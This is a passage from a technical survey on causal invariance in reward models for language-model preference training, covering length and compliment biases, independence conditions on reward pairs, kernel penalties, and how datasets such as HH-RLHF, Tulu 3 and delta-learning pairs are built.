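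Under certain assumptions, the invariant model with the lowest average loss in training also has the lowest loss of any invariant model on every causally compatible distribution. The loss must be squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. The other assumptions depend on the graph:

- Anticausal data need no further assumptions.
- Causal-direction data with selection but no confounding need the association between Z and the label to be purely spurious.
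- Causal-direction data with confounding but no selection need a purely spurious association and an additive effect of the confounder on the label.

The proof uses the standard fact that, for these losses, the best prediction from the Z-free part is the label's average given that part, E[L | X_Z^⊥]. In anticausal data, this average follows by Bayes' rule from how often each label occurs and how the Z-free part is distributed given the label. Both stay the same, so the average does too.

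The earlier anticausal example, where 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones are correct, shows the size of the benefit. The best invariant model predicts a 0.9 probability of a good label for correct answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.33. A model that also uses compliments has a lower training loss, 0.25. If compliments then become four times as common among bad answers as among good ones, reversing the original pattern, the invariant model's loss stays at 0.33 while the other model's rises to 0.58.

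The theorem does not cover a new writer whose good answers are less often correct, since that changes the causal process. It also does not cover a change in the proportion of good answers, but in anticausal data this has a milder effect. The log-odds of every correct prediction from the Z-free part shift by the same amount, so the answers stay in the same order.

The theorem also compares invariant models only with each other. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant model is not minimax in general. Another model can have a smaller worst-case loss across all causally compatible distributions, because the invariant model ignores the entangled part of the text even when that part is useful everywhere. In their counterexample, the text is one bit, which is 1 only if both L and Z are 1, so a 1 proves that the label is 1. But changing Z can change the bit, so an invariant model has to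 ignore it and predict the same probability for every text.

The best invariant model is minimax if, in addition to the earlier assumptions, the association is purely spurious and no value of Z occurs with only one label. A model that gains by using Z under one association must then lose under the opposite one. In preference data, the association may not be purely spurious, in which case a length-invariant reward can discard information that would help on any dataset.

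Anthis and Veitch prove a stronger result for data selected on the label. If the proportion of each label stays the same, the best invariant model is the most accurate of all models on the unselected population. In their experiment on personal incomes with simulated selection, the invariant model was less accurate than an ordinary one on the selected data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unselected data (86.6% against 85.7%). They also simulated errors in the recorded labels, which the theorem does not cover. There, the invariant model was again more accurate than the ordinary one on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%), though a model trained on unbiased data reached 86.7%.

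### The additive assumption in a logistic preference model

The additive assumption applies to causal-direction data with confounding, a plausible description of many human comparisons. Veitch and colleagues write it as

L = g(X_Z^⊥) + g̃(U) + ξ,

where U is the confounder and ξ is noise that averages zero whatever the Z-free part. For a binary label, this means that U raises or lowers the probability of preference by the same amount for every answer.

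A logistic preference model violates this because the effects of reward and rater add inside the logistic function, not in the probability. Suppose a rater prefers an answer to a fixed reference answer with probability σ(r + u), where r is the answer's reward minus the reference's and u is a shift that depends on the rater. Moving u from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 when r = 0, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 when r = 3.

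The theorem's conclusion can then fail. Suppose half of the answers have r = 1 and half have r = −1, independently of the rater. In training, half of the raters have u = 2 and half have u = −2. The first group's prompts tend to draw longer answers, which makes the rater a confounder. The best invariant prediction is (σ(3) + σ(−1))/2 = 0.61 for the better answers and 0.39 for the worse ones. If every rater in deployment has u = 0, the best predictions become 0.73 and 0.27. Raters prefer the answer to the reference half of the time in both settings, so the distributions are causally compatible, but the best invariant model has changed. The gap between the two kinds of answer in log-odds is 0.90 in training and 2 in deployment.

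Statisticians call this property of log-odds non-collapsibility. Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*, describes the same problem in medical trials. Even if a treatment has the same effect on every patient's log-odds, its effect on the population's log-odds depends on the mix of patients. In a linear model, the individual and population effects are equal. In a numerical example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), an individual effect of 1 falls to 0.79 when averaged over two equally common groups, and falls further as the difference between the groups' starting risks grows.

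The ordering of answers is more stable than the gaps between their rewards. For each value of u, σ(r + u) rises with r, so its average over raters does too. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) makes the corresponding point in epidemiology, that non-collapsibility pulls an effect towards zero but never past it. A developer who uses the reward only to pick the best of several answers would therefore make the same choices. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of reward differences, so it could behave differently. The distortion is small when the confounder is weak. With u = ±0.5 in the example, the prediction for the better answers is 0.72, compared with 0.73 without any shift.

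The ordering can change if raters value different things. Suppose experts prefer a technical answer to a simple one 90% of the time, and other raters prefer it 20% of the time. The technical answer wins 55% of comparisons if half of the raters are experts, but only 34% if one in five is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when such differences are hidden, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. That average depends on who did the rating. Veitch and colleagues require additivity because of this kind of interaction between the confounder and the Z-free part.

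Averaging over raters can also yield probabilities that no single set of Bradley–Terry rewards could produce. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when a preference distribution has a Bradley–Terry representation.

A recorded confounder is easier to handle. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt as a potential confounder, the pair of responses as the treatment and the preference as the outcome. A reward model already receives the prompt, so it can learn a different relationship for each kind of prompt. The additive assumption matters most for unrecorded variables, such as the rater's expertise.

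### Equivalence with fairness criteria

Fairness researchers also ask whether a statistical criterion can substitute for a counterfactual one. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) introduces counterfactual fairness and discusses its relation to demographic parity, the counterpart of the marginal condition. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification.

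Silva (2024) rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, with a counterexample that also applies to rewards. Suppose length is unconfounded, and a developer standardizes raw rewards separately for short and long responses, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the raw rewards are Gaussian in both groups, the adjusted rewards have the same distribution in each, so the marginal condition holds.

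Suppose a short response scores one standard deviation above its group's mean. If the rewards of short and long versions have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, its long version would score on average ρ standard deviations above the long group's mean. With ρ = 0.5, that average is half a standard deviation, and individual long versions would vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.87. The adjusted reward is invariant only if ρ = 1, and we cannot estimate ρ from a dataset with one version of each response. Silva concludes that demographic parity does imply counterfactual fairness under some strong causal assumptions, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions and not on parity alone.

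Anthis and Veitch state such an equivalence for three kinds of bias:

- With measurement error, Z affects the recorded label but not the true one, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. Their example is a court dataset where race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it. Raters biased towards long answers would fit the same graph.
- With selection on the label, it is equivalent to equalized odds, the counterpart of the label-conditional condition. In their example, both disease and social status affect who has laboratory results.
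- With selection on the predictors, as in their bank example, it is equivalent to calibration, L ⊥ Z | f(X).

All three equivalences assume that the association is purely spurious and that the data are faithful to the graph, meaning they contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The forward direction of the proof starts with a model that uses only the Z-free part and derives the criterion. The reverse direction needs faithfulness because it ensures that any effect of Z on the output would appear as a dependence.

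Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption for many natural processes, because causal effects rarely cancel exactly. It is harder to defend for a model trained with an independence penalty, since training can reduce the penalty by making the effects of Z cancel. The reward model that rewards compliments only in casual answers is unfaithful in this way. Silva likewise compares building a predictor to satisfy demographic parity with creating an unfaithful distribution. Independence is therefore better evidence of invariance when the model was trained without the penalty.

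Calibration has another weakness when the output is a score rather than a yes-or-no decision. Suppose Q is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the reward is Q + 0.1Z. Each of the four possible scores determines Z, so Z adds no information about the label once the score is known. L ⊥ Z | f(X) therefore holds even though the reward includes a bonus for compliments. Under selection on the predictors, the probability of a good label depends only on Q, so requiring each score to equal that probability would exclude this reward.

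The same name can also refer to different requirements. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under constraints they call demographic parity, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness. Their counterfactual fairness constraint requires the model's average probability of ranking the chosen response higher to be equal across demographic groups, among people with the same value of a permitted attribute such as age. It compares averages for different people and does not restrict how the reward for one response would change under a counterfactual.

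## Applying the conditions to pairs of responses

Veitch and colleagues derived their conditions for one text with one label, but a preference label applies to a pair of texts. To apply the conditions to a reward model, an analyst has to decide what counts as the label of a single response, and whether each response's reward should be independent of the spurious attribute or only the difference between the two rewards. These choices matter because a reward that ignores the attribute entirely can satisfy one version of a condition and fail another.

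### Rewards and reward differences

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of the two responses, and Z₁ and Z₂ the attribute's values in them. The marginal independence condition can apply to each response separately, r₁ ⊥ Z₁ and r₂ ⊥ Z₂, or to the difference between the rewards, r₁ − r₂ ⊥ (Z₁, Z₂). An analyst can check the per-response version by pooling all the responses in the dataset, ignoring which pair each came from.

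Pooling responses across prompts can mask a bias, because adding a constant to both rewards for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, and these constants can offset the bias on average. Suppose half of the prompts are simple and 20% of their responses are long, while the other half are complex and 80% of their responses are long. The model adds 0.6 to the reward of every long response and subtracts 1 from the reward of every response to a complex prompt. These adjustments average −0.2 for both long and short responses, so a check on average rewards finds no length bias. But a long response still gets a bonus of 0.6 whenever it is compared with a short response to the same prompt. The adjustments also have the same variance for long and short responses, so even an MMD penalty might detect little if rewards vary widely for other reasons.

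The condition on differences exposes this bias because the constants cancel. It does not limit the constants, so it is less useful to a developer who compares rewards across prompts.

The label-conditional independence condition also has two versions. The analyst can compare rewards among chosen responses and, separately, among rejected ones, or hold L fixed and compare reward differences across pairs. The response in the first position is chosen when L = 1, and the one in the second position is chosen when L = 0.

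The order of the responses matters when a condition is applied to reward differences. Many datasets list the chosen response first in every pair, so L is always 1. Any condition on the chosen reward minus the rejected reward is then conditional on the label, even if the analyst did not intend it. To check the marginal condition on differences, the analyst first has to randomize the order of the responses within each pair.

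Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use differences of this kind. They train a reward model so that a small classifier, given the difference between the model's internal states for the two responses, cannot tell whether the chosen response is the longer one. They say they want the predicted preference to carry no information about the attribute. But because they always subtract the rejected response's state from the chosen one's, the penalty enforces independence conditional on the label.

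### Deriving the conditions for pairs

In causal-direction data, both responses have arrows into L. Suppose the model generated the two responses independently, nothing else links an attribute to a Z-free part, and nobody filtered the pairs. Then every path from either Z-free part to either attribute has a collider at L, so the two Z-free parts are jointly independent of (Z₁, Z₂). The rewards of an invariant model are too, so both versions of the marginal condition hold.

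Conditioning on L opens the path

Z-free part of response 1 → L ← entangled part of response 1 ← Z₁,

as it did for single texts. It also opens a path that single texts do not have:

Z-free part of response 1 → L ← entangled part of response 2 ← Z₂.

An invariant reward can thus become related to the attribute of the competing response as well.

For an example, let Q = 1 if an answer is correct and Z = 1 if it opens with a compliment, with each decided by a fair coin. The rater prefers the answer with the higher Q + Z and breaks ties at random. An answer's total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its chance of winning against a random opponent is

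total 0: 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8
total 1: 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2
total 2: 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 7/8.

The reward r = Q is perfectly invariant, and half of the answers are correct with or without a compliment. Among chosen answers, however, the proportion that are correct is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/8) = 0.80 for plain answers, and
(7/8) / (7/8 + 1/2) = 0.64 for complimentary ones.

Among rejected answers, the proportions are 0.36 and 0.20, so the invariant reward fails the label-conditional condition in both groups. A chosen answer is also more likely to be correct if it beat an answer with a compliment (80%) than if it beat a plain one (64%).

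According to *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016), statisticians still debate whether collider bias is large enough to matter in practice. In this example, it remains large even if raters care much less about compliments. If they always prefer the correct answer and use compliments only to break ties, the proportion of chosen answers that are correct is 0.83 among those without compliments and 0.70 among those with them. If raters ignore compliments, both proportions are 0.75.

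In anticausal data, a developer first decides which position gets the good answer, and the label L, which records that decision, then influences both texts. If neither text influences the other, every path from a Z-free part to an attribute has L as the middle of a chain or fork, so conditioning on L blocks the path. An invariant reward is then independent of Z among chosen responses and among rejected ones. For the same reason, the reward difference r₁ − r₂ is independent of (Z₁, Z₂) given L.

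The earlier anticausal example extends to pairs. The chosen answer is correct 90% of the time and contains a compliment 80% of the time, compared with 10% and 20% for the rejected answer. The table gives the average difference in the invariant reward Q, first answer minus second, in each kind of data.

| Data and order of answers | Compliment only in second | In both or neither | Only in first |
|---|---|---|---|
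| Causal, random order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal, chosen first | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Anticausal, random order | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Anticausal, chosen first | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The second row shows what would happen if a developer applied a penalty like that of Li and colleagues to human comparisons in which compliments sway the raters. When a plain answer beats a complimentary one, the plain answer must be correct and the complimentary one wrong, but when a complimentary answer wins, the two are often equally correct. An invariant reward has to reproduce this pattern and would be penalized for it.

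Filtering pairs can also break the marginal condition. Developers often discard close comparisons, and Li and colleagues use one dataset that keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by more than 1.0. Suppose the developer in the causal example drops every tie. An answer with a total of 1 then has a 50% chance of staying in the dataset, and an answer with a total of 0 or 2 has a 75% chance. Among the remaining answers, 60% of the complimentary ones are correct, compared with 40% of the plain ones. This filter is a collider because closeness depends on both responses' quality and attributes. An analyst who wants to use the marginal condition should check it on the unfiltered pairs.

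### Causal graphs in papers on reward models

Wang and colleagues' graph includes a true reward R as well as the arrow Z → L for biased raters. The prompt and response, together called T, determine R, and R influences the preference label L. T has the same three parts as in Veitch and colleagues' graphs, written T^{Z,⊥}, T^{L,⊥} and T^{Z∧L}.

Wang and colleagues name different parts as independent of Z in their text and their figure caption. In the text, they say that an invariant model should use only T^{Z,⊥}, the Z-free part, but they base the derivation on the independence of T^{L,⊥}, the label-free part. Under the definitions of Veitch and colleagues, Z can influence the label-free part, so that part need not be independent of Z. Even if it were, this would not establish anything about a model that uses the Z-free part. The caption names T^{Z,⊥} as the independent part, which agrees with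 Veitch and colleagues and is what the derivation requires, so the text probably contains a notation error.

The caption also has a smaller problem. It describes both Z and L as influencing the entangled part, which would be true of anticausal data, but when raters read finished responses, the entangled part influences L.

With the Z-free part in the right place, the derivation works. Two paths lead from it to Z:

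T^{Z,⊥} → R → L ← Z
T^{Z,⊥} → R ← T^{Z∧L} ← Z.

L is a collider on one path and R is a collider on the other, so both paths are closed unless the analyst conditions on L, which opens the path through R as well because L is downstream of R. The graph therefore does not support applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, as Wang and colleagues do in one variant. They justify that variant on practical grounds, saying that developers mainly care about a model's ability to produce chosen responses.

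The graph leaves out the second response, which is harmless if the two responses are independent, since the second only adds more arrows into L. Including the prompt in T is a bigger problem. The prompt belongs to the Z-free part, because the length of a response cannot change the prompt that came before it. But a prompt that asks for an essay makes the response longer, which adds an arrow from the Z-free part to Z, and the marginal condition no longer follows.

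Other papers draw different graphs, and their conditions are not interchangeable:

- Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and both responses as a treatment given to a rater, and the label as the outcome. They do not single out a spurious attribute. Instead they ask when recorded choices reveal what raters would choose for unseen texts, which requires, among other things, that every combination of the relevant features can occur in the data.
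- Liu and colleagues separate a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both responses, from an artifact that depends on the responses alone. If the artifact does not affect the label, the two are independent given the signal, and also given both responses. If the artifact is length, the second condition is empty, because the texts already fix their own lengths, so it would hold even if raters chose by length alone.
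- Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, assume that the true reward is independent of spurious attributes given the query and the attributes that determine quality. This allows length to be correlated with quality, but checking it requires a measure of the quality attributes.
- Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, treat the prompt's intent and an artifact as hidden causes of the response. They use "anti-causal" for recovering these causes from the response. The word does not refer to the direction between text and label, so it gives no reason to use the label-conditional condition. They also assume that the artifact is independent of the prompt, which rules out prompts that call for longer answers.

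*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* states the marginal condition for all non-causal factors at once. Its graph represents how a reward model computes a score and has no node for the preference label, so it does not show whether the data are causal or anticausal. Removing the arrow from non-causal factors to the reward does not guarantee that the reward is independent of length, because the causal factors may be correlated with length.

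### When the prompt affects both quality and length

Suppose hard prompts and easy prompts are equally common. Answers to hard prompts are correct 30% of the time and long 80% of the time, while answers to easy prompts are correct 70% of the time and long 20% of the time. For any prompt, correctness and length are independent. Raters prefer the correct answer, break ties at random and ignore length.

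The invariant reward r = Q now fails both simple conditions. In the whole dataset, the proportion of answers that are correct is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 for long answers, and
0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62 for short ones.

Among chosen answers, 51% are correct for hard prompts and 91% for easy ones. Weighting these by how often each kind of prompt produces long and short answers gives 0.59 for long chosen answers and 0.83 for short ones. The cause is the path

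Z-free part ← prompt → Z,

which does not pass through L, so conditioning on L cannot close it.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their method. They write that, with such a common cause, the penalty discards more information than it needs to. Li and colleagues similarly object that the method of Wang and colleagues risks giving similar scores to groups of responses that really differ. They describe the method as matching the reward distributions of chosen and rejected responses, but its main penalty matches distributions across length bins. The objection still applies if responses of different lengths differ in quality because of the prompt.

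The remedy is to hold the prompt fixed. By the result of Fawkes and Evans, the task is to find a valid adjustment set that includes the prompt. In causal-direction data with no selection, the prompt alone is enough. It closes the path above, all other non-causal paths have a collider at L, and the prompt is not downstream of the response's length. In anticausal data, an adjustment set also needs L to close the paths through the label. The two conditions become

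causal direction: f(X) ⊥ Z | prompt
anticausal: f(X) ⊥ Z | L, prompt.

In the example, 30% of answers to hard prompts and 70% of answers to easy prompts are correct at either length, so the invariant reward passes. The causal condition also holds when raters write their own prompts. A rater's expertise may then affect both the prompt and the label, but L is still a collider on the path from the Z-free part through the rater to Z.

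A dataset with two responses per prompt seems to contain too little information to check independence for each prompt. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) uses a weaker requirement that is easy to compute. If A ⊥ B | D, then

E[A × (B − E[B | D])] = 0.

Take A as the reward, B as length and D as the prompt, and estimate the expected length by averaging the two responses. Adding up the terms for a pair gives

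½ (r₁ − r₂)(Z₁ − Z₂).

Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels. Swapping the responses leaves the product unchanged, so an analyst can use it on files that list the chosen response first without conditioning on the label. In the causal example with compliments, only the chosen response contains a compliment in 7/16 of pairs, and Q then differs by 1/7 on average. Only the rejected response contains one in 1/16 of pairs, and Q then differs by 1. The average product is therefore 7/16 × 1/7 − 1/16 × 1 = 0.

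This check detects only an average linear relationship between reward and length. Unlike the full condition, it would miss a reward model that favours medium-length responses over short and long ones, if the gains and losses balance. It is the wrong check for anticausal data, since its average is 0.24 rather than zero for the invariant reward in the example above. Conditioning on the prompt and the label is also harder in anticausal data, because each prompt usually has only one good response and one bad one. A developer would have to generate several of each, or group similar prompts.

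Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the two responses to a prompt may come from different models. Suppose a stronger model's answers are correct 80% of the time and long 80% of the time, compared with 40% and 20% for a weaker model. Even for a single prompt, 72% of long answers would be correct, compared with 48% of short ones. The analyst therefore has to condition on the model as well as the prompt. This is easy if the developer recorded which model wrote each response.

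An analyst cannot condition on a common cause that was not recorded. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates data in which an unrecorded variable, user engagement, affects both the quality and the length of a response, while length has no effect on preference. A reward that depended only on quality would be invariant to length but correlated with it, and the analyst could not remove the correlation by conditioning on engagement.

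For some prompts, length is a legitimate part of quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that summaries and creative writing have different ideal levels of conciseness. No choice of conditioning set helps here, because the reward should respond to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of reducing the correlation between reward and length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer response. For such prompts, it would be better to treat as spurious only the part of the length that the prompt does not call for.

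### Attributes with many values

Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins for the MMD penalty, and the number of pairs of bins to compare grows quickly as bins are added. For demographic attributes they use 60 bins, which makes 1,770 pairs. They chose this grouping partly to keep enough examples of each kind in a training batch.

Wide bins can also hide a bias. Suppose each bin covers 100 tokens and lengths are spread evenly within it. A bonus that rises from 0 to 1 across each bin and resets to 0 at the start of the next has the same distribution in every bin, so the penalty is zero. Yet a 190-token response gets a bonus 0.8 higher than a 110-token response. Narrower bins would reveal this bias, but each would contain fewer responses.

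Li and colleagues record only which response is longer, instead of binning lengths, because they found it very hard to predict an exact token count from the model's internal state. This works well for pairs, but it doesn't distinguish a gap of 5 tokens from a gap of 500.

Kernel measures use the actual lengths. To test f(X) ⊥ Z | C, where C is the label or another variable to hold fixed, CIRCE extends the centring idea from a single product to a wide class of functions. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* builds it on a 1980 result by Daudin, that the independence holds exactly when

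E[g(X) (h(Z, C) − E[h(Z, C) | C])] = 0

for all square-integrable functions g and h, where X stands for the model's output. The term in the outer brackets is a residual, the part of h(Z, C) that C does not predict. If C is the type of task, for instance, and responses to this type average 300 tokens, a response of 420 tokens has a residual of 120. CIRCE measures whether the reward varies with such residuals.

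Only the attribute's side of the formula needs a regression on C, and this side does not change as the model learns. The developer can therefore fit the regression once, on held-out data, before training starts. During training, the penalty for a batch of B examples is

1/(B(B − 1)) × Σ_{i,j} k(f_i, f_j) k(c_i, c_j) k̃(z_i, z_j),

where k measures the similarity of two values, as in MMD, and k̃ measures the similarity of two residuals. With suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, the population version is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds. An earlier kernel measure, which Quinzan and colleagues used, needs three times as many regressions, two of which the developer has to repeat for every batch.

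CIRCE depends on how well the regression predicts the attribute. Even in favourable conditions, the bound on the regression's contribution to the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of held-out data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The method also assumes that both Z and C have fairly few dimensions, which is true of length and a preference label but not of a prompt. To condition on prompts this way, a developer would have to replace each one with a short summary, such as its topic, difficulty and requested length. Any feature of the prompt that affects both quality and length but is missing from the summary would remain a common cause.

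## How preference datasets are made, and which direction each procedure gives

Developers of open language models usually publish how they made their preference pairs, and that account is the best evidence of causal direction. The order of text and label matters, but so do the developers' choices of which models write the responses and which responses to discard. Either choice can make an invariant reward fail the independence condition that the direction alone would suggest.

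### Comparing finished responses

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset records people's preferences between two finished replies in a conversation. Yang and colleagues, who used its prompts in their experiments, report slightly over 40,000 conversations in each of its helpfulness and harmlessness training sets. The replies exist before anyone judges them, so the data are causal-direction, and the marginal condition applies once the analyst holds the prompt fixed.

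Using an AI judge does not change the direction. In the main procedure of *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, four models picked at random from a pool answer each prompt. GPT-4o rates every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers label the answer with the highest average "chosen" and a random one with a lower average "rejected". *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open family, notes that such judges tend to prefer longer responses. This tendency adds an arrow from length to the label, which the marginal condition allows.

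The condition can still fail because only two of the four answers enter the dataset. The top-rated answer is always included, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance. If compliments affect the ratings, inclusion is a collider. Suppose, as before, that half of the answers are correct and half open with a compliment, independently, and that the judge ranks answers by how many of these properties they have, breaking ties at random. Among all four answers, 50% are correct with or without a compliment. Among the two included, 64% of those with a compliment are correct, compared with 57% of those without.

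Keeping only the best and worst answers makes this much worse. In the same example, 69% of the remaining complimentary answers are correct, compared with 31% of the plain ones. Olmo 3's developers build their judged pairs this way because a larger quality gap improves training. Using the worst answer as the rejected one raised their average benchmark score from 56.3 to 57.4. As with other filters, the analyst has to check the marginal condition on all the answers, including the discarded ones, while also holding the generating model fixed.

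### Writing responses to fit a label

Yang and colleagues' method, RLCD, labels answers by whether an encouraging or a discouraging prompt produced them. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of contrasting descriptions and drew one pair at random each time. They argue that two answers to the same prompt are often too similar for an AI judge to compare reliably. Contrasting prompts produce fewer borderline pairs, but the labels are more accurate on average.

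In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) build response pairs for training an AI judge. A model answers an instruction normally, which gives the better response. It then writes a related but different instruction and answers that one well. This second answer is used as the worse response to the original instruction. They apply this method to 20,582 reasoning prompts.

A rejected answer in this dataset answers a different question, though it may be well written. The altered instruction affects both how badly the answer misses the original question and how long it is. Because this common cause remains even among rejected answers, the analyst has to hold the altered instruction fixed along with the label and the original prompt.

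Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose delta learning in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. It uses model size instead of instructions to determine which response is labeled as chosen. A larger model writes the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one, without anyone comparing the two.

| Procedure | Fixed first | What could change the label afterwards | Condition, with the prompt held fixed |
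|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Two replies | A different rater or an edit to a reply | Marginal |
| Tülu 3, judged pairs | Four responses | A different judge or an edit to a response | Marginal, on all four responses and with the generating model held fixed |
| RLCD | Which response gets the encouraging prompt | Nothing | Label-conditional |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Which response answers the original instruction | Nothing, but a judge can discard the pair | Label-conditional, with the altered instruction also held fixed |
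| Delta learning | Which model writes which response | Nothing | Label-conditional, if quality and length are unrelated within each model's answers |

### Delta learning and the relabelling test

Geng and colleagues wanted to show that a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own. They mostly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO has an implicit reward,

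r(q, a) = β log [π(a | q) / π_ref(a | q)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training and β is a constant. The independence conditions can therefore apply to DPO as well.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can strongly amplify a visible attribute, the number of sections with bold headings. A small model from Meta's open Llama family initially wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO on pairs that favored three sections over two raised the average to 81.1, far more than in any answer in the data. Reversing the labels gave 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of sections gave 6.1. This training was meant to increase the number of sections, but DPO could also amplify an unwanted attribute that tracks the label.

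The main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before its preference training. It kept the Tülu 3 prompts but took the chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 preference data. In a wider test with 21 pairs of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse.

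The most useful experiment for causal direction kept the 3B and 1.5B responses but replaced the model-size labels with GPT-4o's judgments. The two sets of labels agreed 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the model-size labels. Geng and colleagues describe the results as comparable except on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o's labels did worse. That benchmark uses an AI judge and corrects for answer length. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and they suggest that it had learned GPT-4o's preference for length.

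Since the responses were the same, the extra length probably came from the labels. This is evidence for an arrow from length to the label in AI-judged data, but it comes from a single comparison of trained models.

Relabelling makes the label an effect of the texts but does not change how the texts arose, so the generating model is still a common cause of quality and length. In the earlier example, 80% of the stronger model's answers are correct and 80% are long, compared with 40% and 20% for the weaker model, and the two properties are independent within each model. If the stronger model is also the larger one, a judge who gives equal credit for correctness and length, and breaks ties at random, prefers the larger model's answer in 85% of pairs.

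| Proportion of answers that are correct | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Chosen by model size | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chosen by the judge | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A reward that depends only on correctness satisfies the label-conditional condition with the size labels. With the judge's labels, it fails both simple conditions. In both datasets, however, it satisfies

f(X) ⊥ Z | generating model, prompt.

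With size labels, holding the label fixed also holds the generating model fixed. After relabelling, the analyst needs a separate record of which model wrote each response, because the label no longer determines it.

### Why benchmark scores do not test invariance

The similar averages do not show that the two sets of labels led to rewards that are equally insensitive to length. Testing invariance requires comparing the rewards of two versions of one response, which none of these benchmarks does. Many of them check whether an answer is correct, so a model that adds an unnecessary paragraph to a correct answer can get the same score. An average can also hide offsetting differences. GPT-4o's labels led by 4.7 points on TruthfulQA, while the labels based on model size led on AlpacaEval 2.

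A bias towards length can raise benchmark scores. Olmo 3 reports that controlling length during DPO lowered results on mathematics benchmarks, but its developers almost always preferred the more concise model in informal tests.

Data with opposite causal directions can also produce similar scores. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) compares two datasets. The first pairs responses from a 7B and a 3B model and labels them by model size. The second pairs correct and incorrect answers from one stronger model, so the text comes first and its correctness determines the label. Training on either dataset improved the original model's reasoning by a similar amount.

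### When the generating model sets both label and length

In size-labelled data, a reward model can do well by recognizing which model wrote a response. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how far one feature can take it. If the feature appears in a proportion p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller model's, and the two models write independently, guessing the label from that feature alone has accuracy

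½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the rates are 90% and 30%, the accuracy is 80%, and collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce it. The overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of mathematics answers and 30% of coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. Bullet points then do not predict the label across an equal mix of the two subjects, but within each subject they predict it with 70% accuracy.

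In Curci and colleagues' data, the chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs from two Qwen3 models and 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models, but in only 44% to 48% of pairs from OLMo 2 models. The figure for a judged dataset was 55%. In Geng and colleagues' data, chosen responses were shorter on average, at 709 tokens compared with 777 for rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded truncated responses, which may explain part of the disagreement.

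However large the length difference, it does not by itself violate the label-conditional condition. Let M be the model that wrote a response. The path from the Z-free part of the text to length is

Z-free part ← M → Z.

The label is another name for M, so conditioning on it closes the path. The condition holds as long as quality and length are independent within one model's answers to one prompt. It doesn't require the labels to be right, and some are wrong. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks size labels against known answers. About a fifth of pairs had one correct and one incorrect response. Among those, the labels were right in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs on search tasks but only about two thirds on reasoning tasks.

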